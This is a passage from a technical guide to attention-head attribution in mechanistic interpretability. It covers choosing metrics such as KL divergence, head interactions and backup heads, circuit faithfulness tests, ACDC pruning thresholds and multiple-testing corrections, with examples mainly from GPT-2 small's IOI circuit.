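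### When KL divergence or accuracy is the better choice

KL divergence suits tasks with no obvious wrong answer to subtract, and experiments that test whether part of a model reproduces the whole model's behaviour. The logit difference can mislead in such experiments, because leaving out negative heads can give a circuit a higher logit difference than the full model. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) reports this problem in an early version of its automated search for circuits. During a single run on IOI, the logit difference of the remaining circuit ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, while the full model's was 3.55. KL divergence increases whenever the circuit departs from the model in either direction.

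Conmy and colleagues judged KL divergence the least flawed metric they tried, although it worked less well on the Python documentation task. Their argument is about searching for whole circuits. When KL divergence is used to score one head at a time, a head can earn a high score by changing predictions unrelated to the task, such as whether "the" or "a" comes next. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe a similar division in current practice, with the logit difference recommended for general use and KL divergence for the full distribution.

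KL divergence also gives heads with small effects relatively lower scores than logit difference does, because it grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits. At a starting probability of 48%, lowering the answer's logit by 2 gives a divergence of 0.42, while lowering it by a tenth as much gives 0.005, about an eightieth of the score.

Such small values are vulnerable to rounding errors. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard code often returns negative divergences, which are mathematically impossible, when two distributions are close. This happens because the code computes a tiny total from much larger terms that nearly cancel. In circuits from GPT-2 models, the errors affected 19% to 59% of the scores for connections between components. The usual advice is to set negative results to zero, but this hides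 the errors and doesn't correct scores that are wrong but positive. The ranking of the top 1,000 connections did not change in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic but was less stable in 16-bit, so the errors mainly threaten rankings of weak components. Yang and colleagues remove nearly all of the error by computing the divergence directly from the logits with a more stable formula.

The opposite problem arises when the patched model gives a token so little probability that the computer rounds it to zero, which can make the divergence infinite. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) had this problem with Pythia-160M in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They use the logit difference for single-token answers, and a difference in probability when many answers are acceptable, such as all singular verbs against all plural ones. Summing probabilities gives likely verbs more weight, while summing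 logits would weight all verbs equally. Another option is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) uses to score heads. This divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two and cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.693.

Accuracy is the right metric when the question is whether the model still answers correctly. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it suitable for confirming a circuit, where many components change at once and the expected result is close to yes or no. It is also the natural way to test an intervention meant to improve the model, where the logit difference can be a poor substitute. In one of Wang's settings, removing the supporting and suppressing heads together lowered the average logit difference by 0.14 but raised accuracy from 55.6% to 64.0%. These results are compatible.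 If the logit difference moves from −0.1 to 0.1 on one prompt and from 3 to 1 on another, the average falls by 0.9 while the number of correct answers rises from one to two.

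## Heads that depend on, replace or reinforce one another

The noising scores of individual heads often do not add up to the performance drop from corrupting them all at once, because the heads do not contribute independently. When a step requires two heads, corrupting either one causes the full drop, so adding their scores counts it twice. When either head is enough for the step, corrupting only one causes no drop, so both score zero even though corrupting them together would lower performance.

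### AND and OR arrangements

Heimersheim and Nanda describe these cases with a component C that reads from two heads, A and B, and passes its result to the output. Suppose A and B each have the value 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, and performance equals C. Write C(a, b) for the value of C when A is a and B is b. The definitions then become:

noising score of A = C(1, 1) − C(0, 1)

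denoising score of A = C(1, 0) − C(0, 0)

| Arrangement | Noising score of A | Denoising score of A | Drop from corrupting A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 |
| C = A OR B | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 |
| C = A + B | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 2 |

B has the same scores as A. Noising finds both heads in the AND arrangement, but their scores add up to twice the joint drop. It finds neither head in the OR arrangement. Denoising does the opposite. Noising and denoising both give the right total only when the heads' contributions simply add. Heimersheim and Nanda reach the same conclusion, although they twice write "denoising" in the OR case where they must mean noising.

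They give a later head, B, that depends on an earlier head, A, as an example of an AND. But if B only passes on what A sends, restoring A also restores B, and both heads get full scores in both directions. The AND pattern appears when B also needs something else that the corruption has removed.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the gap between the two scores an interaction:

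interaction = noising score − denoising score

In the table, the interaction is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for the sum. A positive interaction means the head contributes more when the rest of the model has clean information, and a negative one means it contributes less.

One experiment measured the effects of restoring and corrupting each head of GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of indirect object identification (IOI) prompts corrupted with three unrelated names. Restoring name mover head 9.9 in the corrupted run (denoising) raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head did. Corrupting it in the clean run (noising) lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, which ranked twelfth. Induction head 5.5 had the second-highest noising score, but its denoising score of 0.020 ranked nineteenth.

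Head 5.5's low denoising score probably reflects an AND arrangement, since the corrupted prompt contains no "Mary" for the name movers to copy, whatever head 5.5 outputs. The same applies to the other early heads in the circuit. All nine previous token, duplicate token and induction heads had noising scores in the top 26, but only head 5.5 also had a denoising score in the top 26.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove that the interaction cannot exceed the product of three quantities: how much the corruption changes the head's output, how much it changes everything that bypasses the head, and the curvature of the later layers' response. Similar prompts therefore give small interactions. When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the noising and denoising rankings in GPT-2 small had a correlation of 0.996. On IOI with three unrelated names, the correlation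 was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. The effect of prompt similarity helps explain why heads looked independent to Vig and colleagues, who changed only "she" to "he".

Using very similar prompts does not solve the problem, because some heads act almost entirely through interactions. When the corruption only swapped the two names, the rankings agreed much better (0.919), but all four induction heads dropped out of the top 26 for noising.

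### Gates in circuit discovery

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) sorted the connections in a circuit by running automated searches with both noising and denoising. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER, meaning a plain sum, if both did.

To check the labels on IOI, they removed either one or two connections leading into the same component, repeated this 30 times per component, and measured the change in KL divergence. For AND connections, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. Removing one OR connection did very little damage. For ADDER connections, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The OR connections came almost entirely from heads with the same function, while the AND connections usually joined heads with different functions.

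The OR arrangement also explains why some searches give a different circuit each time. Suppose a search tests A first and permanently removes it because B alone is enough. The search must then keep B. If it had tested B first, it would have removed B and kept A. When Chen and colleagues combined noising and denoising, the circuits varied less between runs.

The labels depend on how many connections each search keeps. If the noising search keeps many more than the denoising search, some ADDER connections will appear only in the noising list and be mislabeled as ANDs. Chen and colleagues reduce this error by keeping the same number from each search. Real heads are rarely all-or-nothing, though, and a positive interaction does not always mean that two heads work together. The negative name movers also have positive interactions, although they lower the score of the right answer.

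### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads while checking whether they had missed any name movers. Knocking out all three known name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%. With those heads still knocked out, they repeated path patching to see which heads now affected the logits directly. They chose eight that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a cutoff they call arbitrary.

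Of the eight heads, four resemble name movers, two copy both names about equally, and head 11.2 favours the subject. The negative name movers also contributed to the recovery, because they did less harm after the knockout, and head 10.7 began to help.

Wang and colleagues suspected that this redundancy came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, which could teach the remaining parts to compensate. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in models trained without dropout. When they removed one attention layer, another made up for part of the loss.

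This response is now called self-repair. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads from models of several families and sizes, using general training text instead of one narrow task. Self-repair occurred across these models, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from prompt to prompt. On some prompts, later components restored more than the head had contributed.

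When a head is removed, small sets of neurons in later layers can offset the loss, and so can a change in the final rescaling of the residual stream. The rescaling can compensate even if no other component changes its output. Suppose the heads together contribute 4 to the logit difference before rescaling, and the model divides by 1. Removing a head that contributes 1 leaves 3, but it may also shrink the residual stream so that the model now divides by 0.9. The logit difference is then 3.33, so it drops by 0.67 instead of 1.

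### How a backup changes the ranking

Self-repair can put heads in the wrong order. In this invented example, only head A has backups:

| Head | Direct contribution | Restored by backups | Noising score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

Head A contributes more than twice as much as B but ranks below it. The 0.7 is realistic. Heimersheim and Nanda quote the same share from McGrath and colleagues, and point out that the remaining 0.3 is usually large enough to notice. That helps a researcher who only wants to find A, but it still leaves A ranked below B.

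Dividing every score by 0.3 would not correct the ranking, because B has no backup and the amount that backups restore varies between prompts. If the backups restored 1.2, A would score −0.2 and look like a negative head. Path patching avoids the problem by holding the later heads at their clean outputs, which would give A a score of 1.0. But it leaves out any useful effect A has through those heads.

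The backups' own scores can be even more misleading. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that no measurement of single heads in the intact model can distinguish a completely inactive backup from a head that does nothing. Their method therefore scores each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of heads, and ranks the heads by how much their effect grows. In GPT-2 small, the second round covers the 141 heads besides the three name movers, which roughly doubles the number of runs in an ordinary sweep.

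On IOI, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. As a control, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets whose removal did about as much damage as removing the name movers. Removing the 16 closest matches instead gave an average of 40%, so the result does not come from damaging the model in general.

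The method works less well where nobody has identified the backup heads. Its ranking agreed with directly measured repair in eleven of twelve tests on several mechanisms, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The researcher also has to know which heads to remove first.

### Do backups switch on?

Gong and colleagues also measured how the backups respond when the name movers are knocked out. The logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. The backups therefore compensate for some of the loss, though they were already contributing before the knockout.

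Results for individual backups are more mixed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared each one's noising score before and after corrupting the name movers. Three of the four that resemble name movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) scored about the same both times. The score of 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and that of 11.2 from −0.36 to 0.24. These scores include effects through later heads, while Wang and colleagues chose the backups by direct effect alone, so both results can be right. Still, it is misleading to describe all eight as heads that take over only when the name movers fail.

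Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of self-repair is not a reaction to damage at all. In their account, some later components respond to a head's signal all the time, by pushing against it. Removing the head removes the opposition as well, which looks like repair. They describe a later component's contribution with a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

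Here λ is the strength of the signal, which is 1 on the clean prompt, 0 halfway between the two prompts and −1 when the signal comes entirely from the opposite prompt. The constant "own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the signal. If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight, and its contribution rises as the signal weakens.

Suppose head A from the invented example works this way, contributing 1.0 while a counterweight responds with −0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. Removing the head's signal brings both parts to zero, so the noising score is again 0.3. This time the score fairly measures what the head adds to the intact model, because the head's signal also causes the counterweight's response.

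An ordinary knockout cannot show which account is right because it compares only two states, and a straight line fits any two points. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal in steps. A component that switches on only after serious damage should stay flat at first and then rise, whereas a counterweight should change steadily.

They tested this on true-or-false questions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to the responses at three strengths predicted the responses at two intermediate strengths with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. On IOI in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. The evidence is strongest for the true-or-false task, but most of the components there were much smaller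 than heads, and the researchers had selected them for their connection to words such as "true" and "false".

Both processes may occur in the same model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. The backup heads responded more strongly with each removal, while suppression from another group of heads fell almost to zero. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads did not reproduce the backups' response, so a direct release of opposition cannot explain all of it.

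### Removing heads in groups

Since single scores can miss these relationships, researchers also corrupt several heads together. For two heads, the joint drop is

joint drop = noising score of A + noising score of B + cross-interaction

The cross-interaction is the change in one head's score once the other is corrupted. It is −1 in the AND arrangement and 1 in the OR arrangement. With more heads, the formula gains a term for every pair, every group of three and so on, and single-head scores don't measure any of these terms.

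In the IOI circuit, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and one of the nine earlier heads that supply it with information. Every cross-interaction was negative, from −0.004 to −0.503, as expected for heads that handle the same information in sequence. Pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover all had positive cross-interactions, because corrupting the S-inhibition head reduces the harm done by the negative name mover. For example, corrupting head 8.6 halved the harm done by head 10.7, from −1.25 to −0.62.

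The same study found that corrupting more heads can do less damage. Corrupting the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The drop was smaller with all heads corrupted on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The other 118 heads help while the circuit works, since corrupting them alone lowered the logit difference by 1.44. When the circuit is already corrupted, they favour the wrong name, and corrupting them too raised the logit difference by 1.08.

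The effects of some groups of heads nearly add up, as in Wang's study of heads that support or suppress a label. Wang and colleagues found something similar for two signals inside the S-inhibition heads, the position of the repeated name and the name itself. They replaced each signal separately and together. A simple sum, with 2.31 for position and 0.99 for the name, predicted the logit difference with an average error of 7% of its original value. Researchers therefore need to test in each case whether effects add up.

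### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three group tests for a circuit. Let M be the whole model and C the circuit. F(C) is the average logit difference after knocking out everything outside C, which they did by replacing outputs with averages.

**Faithfulness** is the gap between the circuit and the model:

|F(M) − F(C)|

For the IOI circuit it was 0.46, or 13% of the full logit difference of 3.56, which leaves the reported 87%.

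A faithful circuit can still leave out important heads. If a model runs two identical circuits in an OR arrangement, either one performs the task alone, so a researcher who finds only one gets a perfect faithfulness score. **Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to respond alike when the researcher removes any set of heads K from both:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every K in C

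In the example with two identical circuits, removing the known circuit leaves nothing of C, but the model still performs the task with the other circuit, so the gap is large.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets K, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. The gaps were small for ten random sets and for each whole class of heads. Gaps of up to 3.09 appeared only when they built sets greedily, adding one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not explain most of them. A few random knockouts can therefore establish little about completeness.

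Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads, the negative name movers or the weaker induction and duplicate token heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, but random and class knockouts easily showed that it was incomplete. If they had judged by faithfulness alone, they would have preferred the simpler circuit even though it explained less.

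**Minimality** checks for unnecessary heads. For each head v in the circuit, there must be some set K whose removal makes v matter:

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| should be large for at least one K

The set K accounts for redundancy. A backup head may do nothing until the name movers are removed, so removing only the backup would make it look unnecessary. Every head in the IOI circuit passed the minimality test, but the smallest effects were only about 1% of the original logit difference. Minimality is also easier to satisfy than completeness, because it requires only one suitable K for each head, whereas a single bad K refutes completeness.

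Later studies often use narrower tests of completeness. Gong and colleagues measured the gap for only one K, the three name movers. The gap was 0.47 for a circuit without backups and 0.30 for the circuit that Wang and colleagues described. Adding the eight heads selected by Gong and colleagues' method brought it to 0.24. Eight heads chosen only for their large effects after the knockout brought it to 0.18, but removing them poorly matched the effect of removing the known backups. A good completeness score on one knockout therefore doesn't prove that a circuit contains the right heads.

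Chen and colleagues instead remove the circuit from the model and measure how badly the model performs without it. Among circuits with the same number of connections, removing those found by noising and denoising together did more damage than removing those found by noising alone. Both kinds of circuit were about equally faithful, so a faithfulness test would not have revealed the improvement.

### Six choices behind one percentage

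The figure of 87% also depends on how the researcher runs the test. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices that define an ablation test:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | Heads and MLPs; separate queries, keys and values; neurons; features |
| What to replace | A component's whole output; a single connection; a full path from input to output |
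| Replacement value | Output from another prompt; zeros; an average; noise |
| Token positions | All of them; only those named in the hypothesis |
| Direction | Corrupt a clean run; restore a corrupted run |
| Set of components | The circuit; everything outside it |

In a review of seven earlier studies, no two had made the same methodological choices. What counts as success depends on both the direction of the intervention and the set of components it targets. When a researcher corrupts parts of a clean run, performance should stay high if those parts are everything outside the circuit, and collapse if they are the circuit itself.

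Miller and colleagues then varied the test while keeping the IOI circuit the same:

| Change to the test | Effect on measured faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Replace connections instead of whole outputs | Much higher |
| Use outputs from another prompt instead of averages | Lower, though not significantly so for connections |
| Replace outputs at every position, not just those outside the hypothesis | Lower |
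| Compute the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

When Miller and colleagues replaced individual connections only at the positions in the hypothesis, the median score was well over 100%. They find this worrying because the hypothesis specifies connections and positions, so this version of the test represents it best. A circuit can score above 100% if the test removes parts of the model that normally lower the logit difference. Some other combinations gave scores below 0%.

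The last row of the table concerns whether to average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. The second prompt raises this average above 100% because the full model's logit difference on it is so small.

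For the same reason, the percentages for a few individual prompts reached the tens of thousands. Even the middle half of the prompts could span about 50 percentage points, and scores were consistently higher when the subject came first in the opening clause. A circuit can therefore match the model on average without matching it on many individual sentences.

### Using faithfulness to check a ranking

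To check a ranking of heads, a researcher can keep the highest-scoring heads, knock out the rest and measure the remaining performance. This tests the heads as a set but not their order, since reordering the kept heads doesn't change the result.

Redundancy causes a further problem. Suppose A and B form an OR arrangement worth 1.0, and a third head, D, adds 0.4 by itself. The full model scores 1.4:

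| Head | Noising score | Denoising score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0 | 1.0 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Denoising ranks heads A and B highest, but keeping them preserves only 1.0 out of 1.4, or 71% of performance. Keeping A and D, the most faithful pair, would preserve 100%, although the model also uses B. Noising ranks D first but cannot distinguish A and B from heads that do nothing, so it could find A and D only by luck.

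Chen and colleagues show that this holds generally for their gates. The smallest circuit with the best faithfulness includes every AND and ADDER connection but only one from each OR, while the smallest with the best completeness includes every OR and ADDER connection but only one from each AND. A researcher who wants to know every head that can do a job should therefore not choose the smallest faithful set. Knocking out the top heads together, then scoring the remaining heads again, can reveal substitutes that the first ranking missed.

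The replacement value in the faithfulness test also has to suit the question. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny transformer whose weights they compiled from a known program. One connection carried only information about token positions, which was the same on every prompt. Replacing its value with one from another prompt changed nothing, but replacing it with zeros broke the computation, so the connection belongs in the circuit only under the test with zeros. Similarly, zeros can reveal heads in IOI that make the model produce a name at all. A ranking made with replacement tokens could therefore fail a test with zeros because it leaves out heads that the token replacement wasn't designed to detect.

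## Setting the threshold for a meaningful drop

A sweep over the attention heads in GPT-2 small produces 144 scores, almost none of them exactly zero, so a researcher has to decide how large a drop must be for a head to be listed. A head may not belong on the list because its effect is too small to matter, or because the effect might vanish on another set of prompts. Most rules in use are based only on the size of the scores, so the list can include heads whose drops were large by chance.

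### Rules based on size

In the IOI study, Wang and colleagues picked out heads whose effects stood out in a plot. Zhang and Nanda used a cut-off of two standard deviations from the mean effect across heads instead of judging by eye. This rule works with any metric, but it compares heads only with one another, so it tends to flag some even when none matters. If all 144 scores were Gaussian noise, about 4.6%, or six or seven heads, would be flagged.

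The rule can also miss heads that matter, because strong heads raise the standard deviation and so the cut-off. Suppose three heads score 1.0, four score 0.25 and the other 137 score 0. The average is 0.028 and the standard deviation is 0.148, so the cut-off is 0.028 + 2 × 0.148, or about 0.32, and the four moderate heads fall below it. Without the top three heads, the cut-off drops to about 0.09 and the same four heads are above it. Repeating the rule after setting aside the heads already found would therefore detect these four, but on pure noise a second round would add about five more false detections.

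If many heads contribute equally, the rule may detect none of them. When 28 of 144 heads score 1 and the rest score 0, the cut-off is 0.99 and all 28 pass, but with 29 such heads it rises just above 1 and none pass. On IOI, all the heads that Zhang and Nanda detected belonged to the published circuit of 26. However, they called the list far from complete and concluded that finding the whole circuit also requires path patching and manual inspection.

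Another option is a fixed share of the model's performance, such as the 1% of the logit difference that every head in the IOI circuit reached in the minimality test. One percent of the logit difference of 3.56 is 0.036, which changes the odds of "Mary" over "John" by about 4%. Wang and colleagues called this effect nontrivial, but 1% was the smallest effect they observed, not a threshold they had set beforehand. With a fixed share, one head's result does not depend on how strong the others are. With few prompts, however, useless heads can exceed 1% by chance.

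Many studies keep the k heads with the highest scores, as Todd and colleagues did with k = 10 and Nguyen and colleagues did for each type of corruption. This makes lists from different experiments the same length, but it returns k heads however many the task depends on. The cutoff can also fall between heads with nearly equal scores. When Wessel gave Gemma 2-2B a single example of a pattern, the fourth and fifth strongest heads for encoding the rule, heads 3.1 and 3.0, both scored 0.14 to two decimal places. A top-four list would have included 3.1 and left out 3.0.

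*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) ranks heads by their sensitivity to a problem's content or to its abstract structure, then zeroes the top k heads for every k from none to half of all heads. Testing this range shows whether a conclusion holds only for certain values of k.

A performance target can also determine how much of a ranking to keep. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) ranked the connections between components by the absolute size of their estimated effects, then looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. They used binary search over sizes from one connection to 5% of all connections, trying a smaller circuit when one reached 80% and a larger one when it didn't. This method is certain to find the smallest size only if performance never falls as the circuit grows. Negative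 heads can violate that condition because the ranking ignores signs, so the next connection added may be harmful and push performance back below 80%.

Researchers can also plot circuit size against performance and choose a point on the curve. Conmy and colleagues plotted the number of connections in each circuit against its KL divergence from the full model, measured on separate test prompts. The best candidates are circuits for which no other circuit is both smaller and closer to the model. Unless the curve has a sharp bend, researchers still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller circuit.

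These rules can disagree badly even without noise. Take the seven useful heads from the example above, and suppose that their effects add up to the model's whole logit difference of 4:

| Rule | Heads kept |
|---|---|
| Two standard deviations from the average | The 3 strong heads |
| At least 1% of the logit difference | All 7 useful heads |
| Top 10 | All 7 useful heads and 3 that do nothing |
| Smallest set that keeps 80% of performance | The 3 strong heads and 1 of the 4 moderate ones |

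### The pruning step in ACDC

ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery, builds the cut-off into the search itself. Conmy and colleagues designed it to test connections rather than whole heads. It starts with the complete model and works backwards from the output to the input. At each connection, it takes these steps:

1. Replace the value that passes along the connection with its value on the corrupted prompt. Leave all earlier permanent replacements in place.
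2. Measure the average KL divergence between the intact model's predictions and the new ones.
3. If the divergence has risen by less than a chosen number τ, make the replacement permanent. Otherwise, restore the connection.

In symbols, ACDC removes a connection if

D(model ‖ circuit without the connection) − D(model ‖ current circuit) < τ

where D is the KL divergence. The connections that survive form the circuit. A larger τ removes more of them.

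The cut-off limits how much each removal can increase the divergence, but not the total increase. If τ is 0.004, ACDC could remove 1,000 connections, adding 0.003 each time, and finish with a divergence of 3. The order in which ACDC tests connections can also change the result, as in the OR arrangement, and Conmy and colleagues found that this happened on one of their tasks.

Their experiments on the small model that completes Python documentation show how much τ matters. The last row is their reconstruction of a circuit that earlier researchers proposed by hand.

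| Circuit | Connections | KL divergence | Average logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Proposed by hand | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

With the larger threshold τ, ACDC nearly reproduces the hand-made circuit, but neither circuit favours the right answer on average. With the smaller τ, ACDC finds a circuit that performs the task but has more than seven times as many connections. This circuit also includes head 1.2, a supporting head that ACDC drops at the larger τ. Choosing τ to match a published circuit is therefore risky unless that circuit itself passes the performance test.

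On IOI, a run with τ = 0.0575 found nine heads, all in the published circuit, but missed the negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10. A run with τ = 0.00398 included both, but it kept 443 of 32,923 connections and added many heads that the IOI study does not list, such as 9.2 and 11.11. Conmy and colleagues regard many of these additions as extraneous, but they also warn that the published circuits probably miss important connections, so some of the additions could be real.

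When ACDC uses the logit difference instead of KL divergence, it does not find the negative name movers at any threshold. This is probably because removing a harmful connection raises the logit difference. The drop is then negative, which is below every positive τ, so ACDC prunes the connection. Removing the connection also raises the KL divergence, so under that metric ACDC can keep it if τ is small enough.

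Conmy and colleagues compared metrics over a range of values of τ by measuring how well ACDC separated the connections in published circuits from the rest. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives about 0.5. For IOI, ACDC scored 0.87 with KL divergence but 0.59 with the logit difference. On the year task, it scored 0.85 with KL divergence and 0.46 with the difference in probability between valid and invalid years. The choice of metric made almost no difference on the Python task, where ACDC scored 0.98 with KL divergence and 0.97 with the logit difference. Adjusting τ therefore does not always make up for an unsuitable metric.

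### Uncertain drops and tiny ones

None of these cut-offs takes account of how precisely the experiment measured each score. A noising score is an average over prompt pairs, and its uncertainty depends on how much the drop varies between them:

standard error = s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of one head's drop across prompt pairs, and n is the number of pairs. The average drop plus or minus about two standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. The two-deviation rule instead uses the spread of average scores between heads. Running more prompts shrinks the standard error towards zero but does not remove real differences between heads.

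Two invented heads show why statistical significance and practical importance need separate tests:

| Head | Average drop | s | Prompt pairs | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.5 | 200 | 0.035 | −0.02 to 0.12 |
| A | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2,000 | 0.011 | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | 25 | 0.4 | −0.3 to 1.3 |

With 2,000 pairs, head A's effect is clearly above zero but is only 1.4% of a logit difference of 3.56. Head B may be ten times as important, but 25 pairs are too few to rule out that it has no effect, so it is better to run more prompts than to drop it from the list.

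The formula treats the prompt pairs as independent samples of the task. Sentences from the same template resemble one another, so they carry less information than the same number of independent samples would. Conmy and colleagues used 50 IOI examples from a single template. A standard error from such a set would describe how the result varies with the names but not with the wording.

### Testing 144 heads at once

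A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of flagging a head that does nothing. When no effect is real, the expected number of false positives in m such tests is m times the significance level (*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, 2026). GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so the expected number is 144 × 0.05, or about 7. If the tests were independent, the chance of getting no false positives would be less than one in a thousand.

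The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 144 heads, the p-value for each head must be at most 0.05 / 144, or about 0.00035, which keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. Heads with moderate effects often miss this threshold.

The Benjamini-Hochberg correction tolerates a few errors and instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives on the list. The researcher chooses this share, q, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The head at rank k has the limit

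k × q / 144

The list then includes every head up to the last rank whose p-value is within its limit. For example, suppose q is 10% and the tenth smallest p-value is 0.006. The limit at that rank is 10 × 0.10 / 144, or 0.0069, so the tenth head passes. If all later p-values exceed their limits, the list has ten heads, and about one of them may be a false positive. Bonferroni might have kept only three or four.

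In the study of heads that support or suppress a label, Wang combined this correction with a minimum effect size. A head had to pass the Benjamini-Hochberg test at q = 10%, and its average effect had to be at least 5% of the change produced by altering the rule in the examples. Across six combinations of model and task, 111 heads passed the test, but 30 of them had effects below the minimum, leaving 81.

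The significance test checks whether an effect differs from zero, not whether it exceeds the 5% cut-off. In Pythia-410M, head 12.0 had an effect of −5.4% on one task, so it was listed as a suppressing head. Its 95% interval ran from −7.4% to −3.5%, so the true effect could be on either side of the cut-off. Head 11.4 had a much larger effect of −22.1%, with an interval from −36.7% to −8.3%, so a researcher can be confident that it belongs on the list but still know little about where it ranks.

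### Permutation tests

Wessel set the threshold for the heads that follow ABA and ABB patterns with a permutation test, which derives the cut-off from the data. If a head has no effect, a positive score on one prompt pair is as likely as an equally large negative one. The test therefore creates artificial results in which no head matters:

1. For each prompt pair, flip the sign of the scores with a probability of one half.
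2. Recalculate every head's average and record the highest.
3. Repeat 5,000 times.
4. Use the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the cut-off.

Because the cut-off comes from the highest average among all the heads, the chance of any false positive across the whole model is about 5%. The test does not assume that the scores are normally distributed. If each flip applies to all heads at once, the test also preserves the correlations between heads, which a Bonferroni correction does not take into account. In Gemma 2-2B, 29 of the 208 heads passed for at least one of the two rules when the prompt contained ten examples.

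The cut-off applies only to high positive averages, so this version of the test cannot identify negative heads. To find both kinds, a researcher would record the largest absolute average in step 2.

### Random heads as controls

Disturbing almost any group of heads may change a model's answers, so a significant effect does not by itself make the chosen heads special. Researchers therefore compare the effect with that of disturbing the same number of randomly chosen heads, as Gupta and colleagues did in their study of misleading hints.

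The、size of the effect attributed to the selected heads can depend on the control. In one of Wessel's experiments, patching the selected heads raised Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy on the ABA rule from 59.5% to 94.5%, but patching random heads also raised it, to 66.5%. A researcher who compared only with the unpatched model would have attributed all 35 points to the selected heads, although 7 of those points may have little to do with which heads received the patch.

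A single random set of heads is a poor control because random sets can differ so much. *Inherited Heads* (2026) reports results for five random sets of 29 heads in Ultravox, a language model that accepts audio. All five had the same number of heads in each layer, yet their accuracy at steering the model ranged from 0.8% to 65%. In Qwen2-Audio, another audio model, five random sets of 34 heads ranged only from 13.3% to 15.8%. Depending on which random set was drawn, the selected heads in Ultravox could look far better or far worse than random heads. Resampling the test questions would not reveal this problem, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of control heads.

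The number of random sets also limits how strong the evidence can be. A rank test counts how many of R random sets do at least as well as the selected one:

p = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as well) / (R + 1)

With R random control sets, p cannot be below 1/(R + 1), even if the selected set beats every control. This minimum is 0.17 for five sets, 0.048 for 20 and 0.004 for 250. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, uses 20 random sets for most comparisons and 250 for two of them. With 20 sets, the lowest possible p is just under 0.05, so the result could not remain significant at the 5% level after a correction for several tests.

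*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) compares each candidate group with five random control groups and reports z-scores, which express the difference in standard deviations. Five groups give only a rough estimate of the spread between random groups, so a z-score based on that estimate would have to exceed about 3, rather than the usual 2, to be significant at the 5% level.

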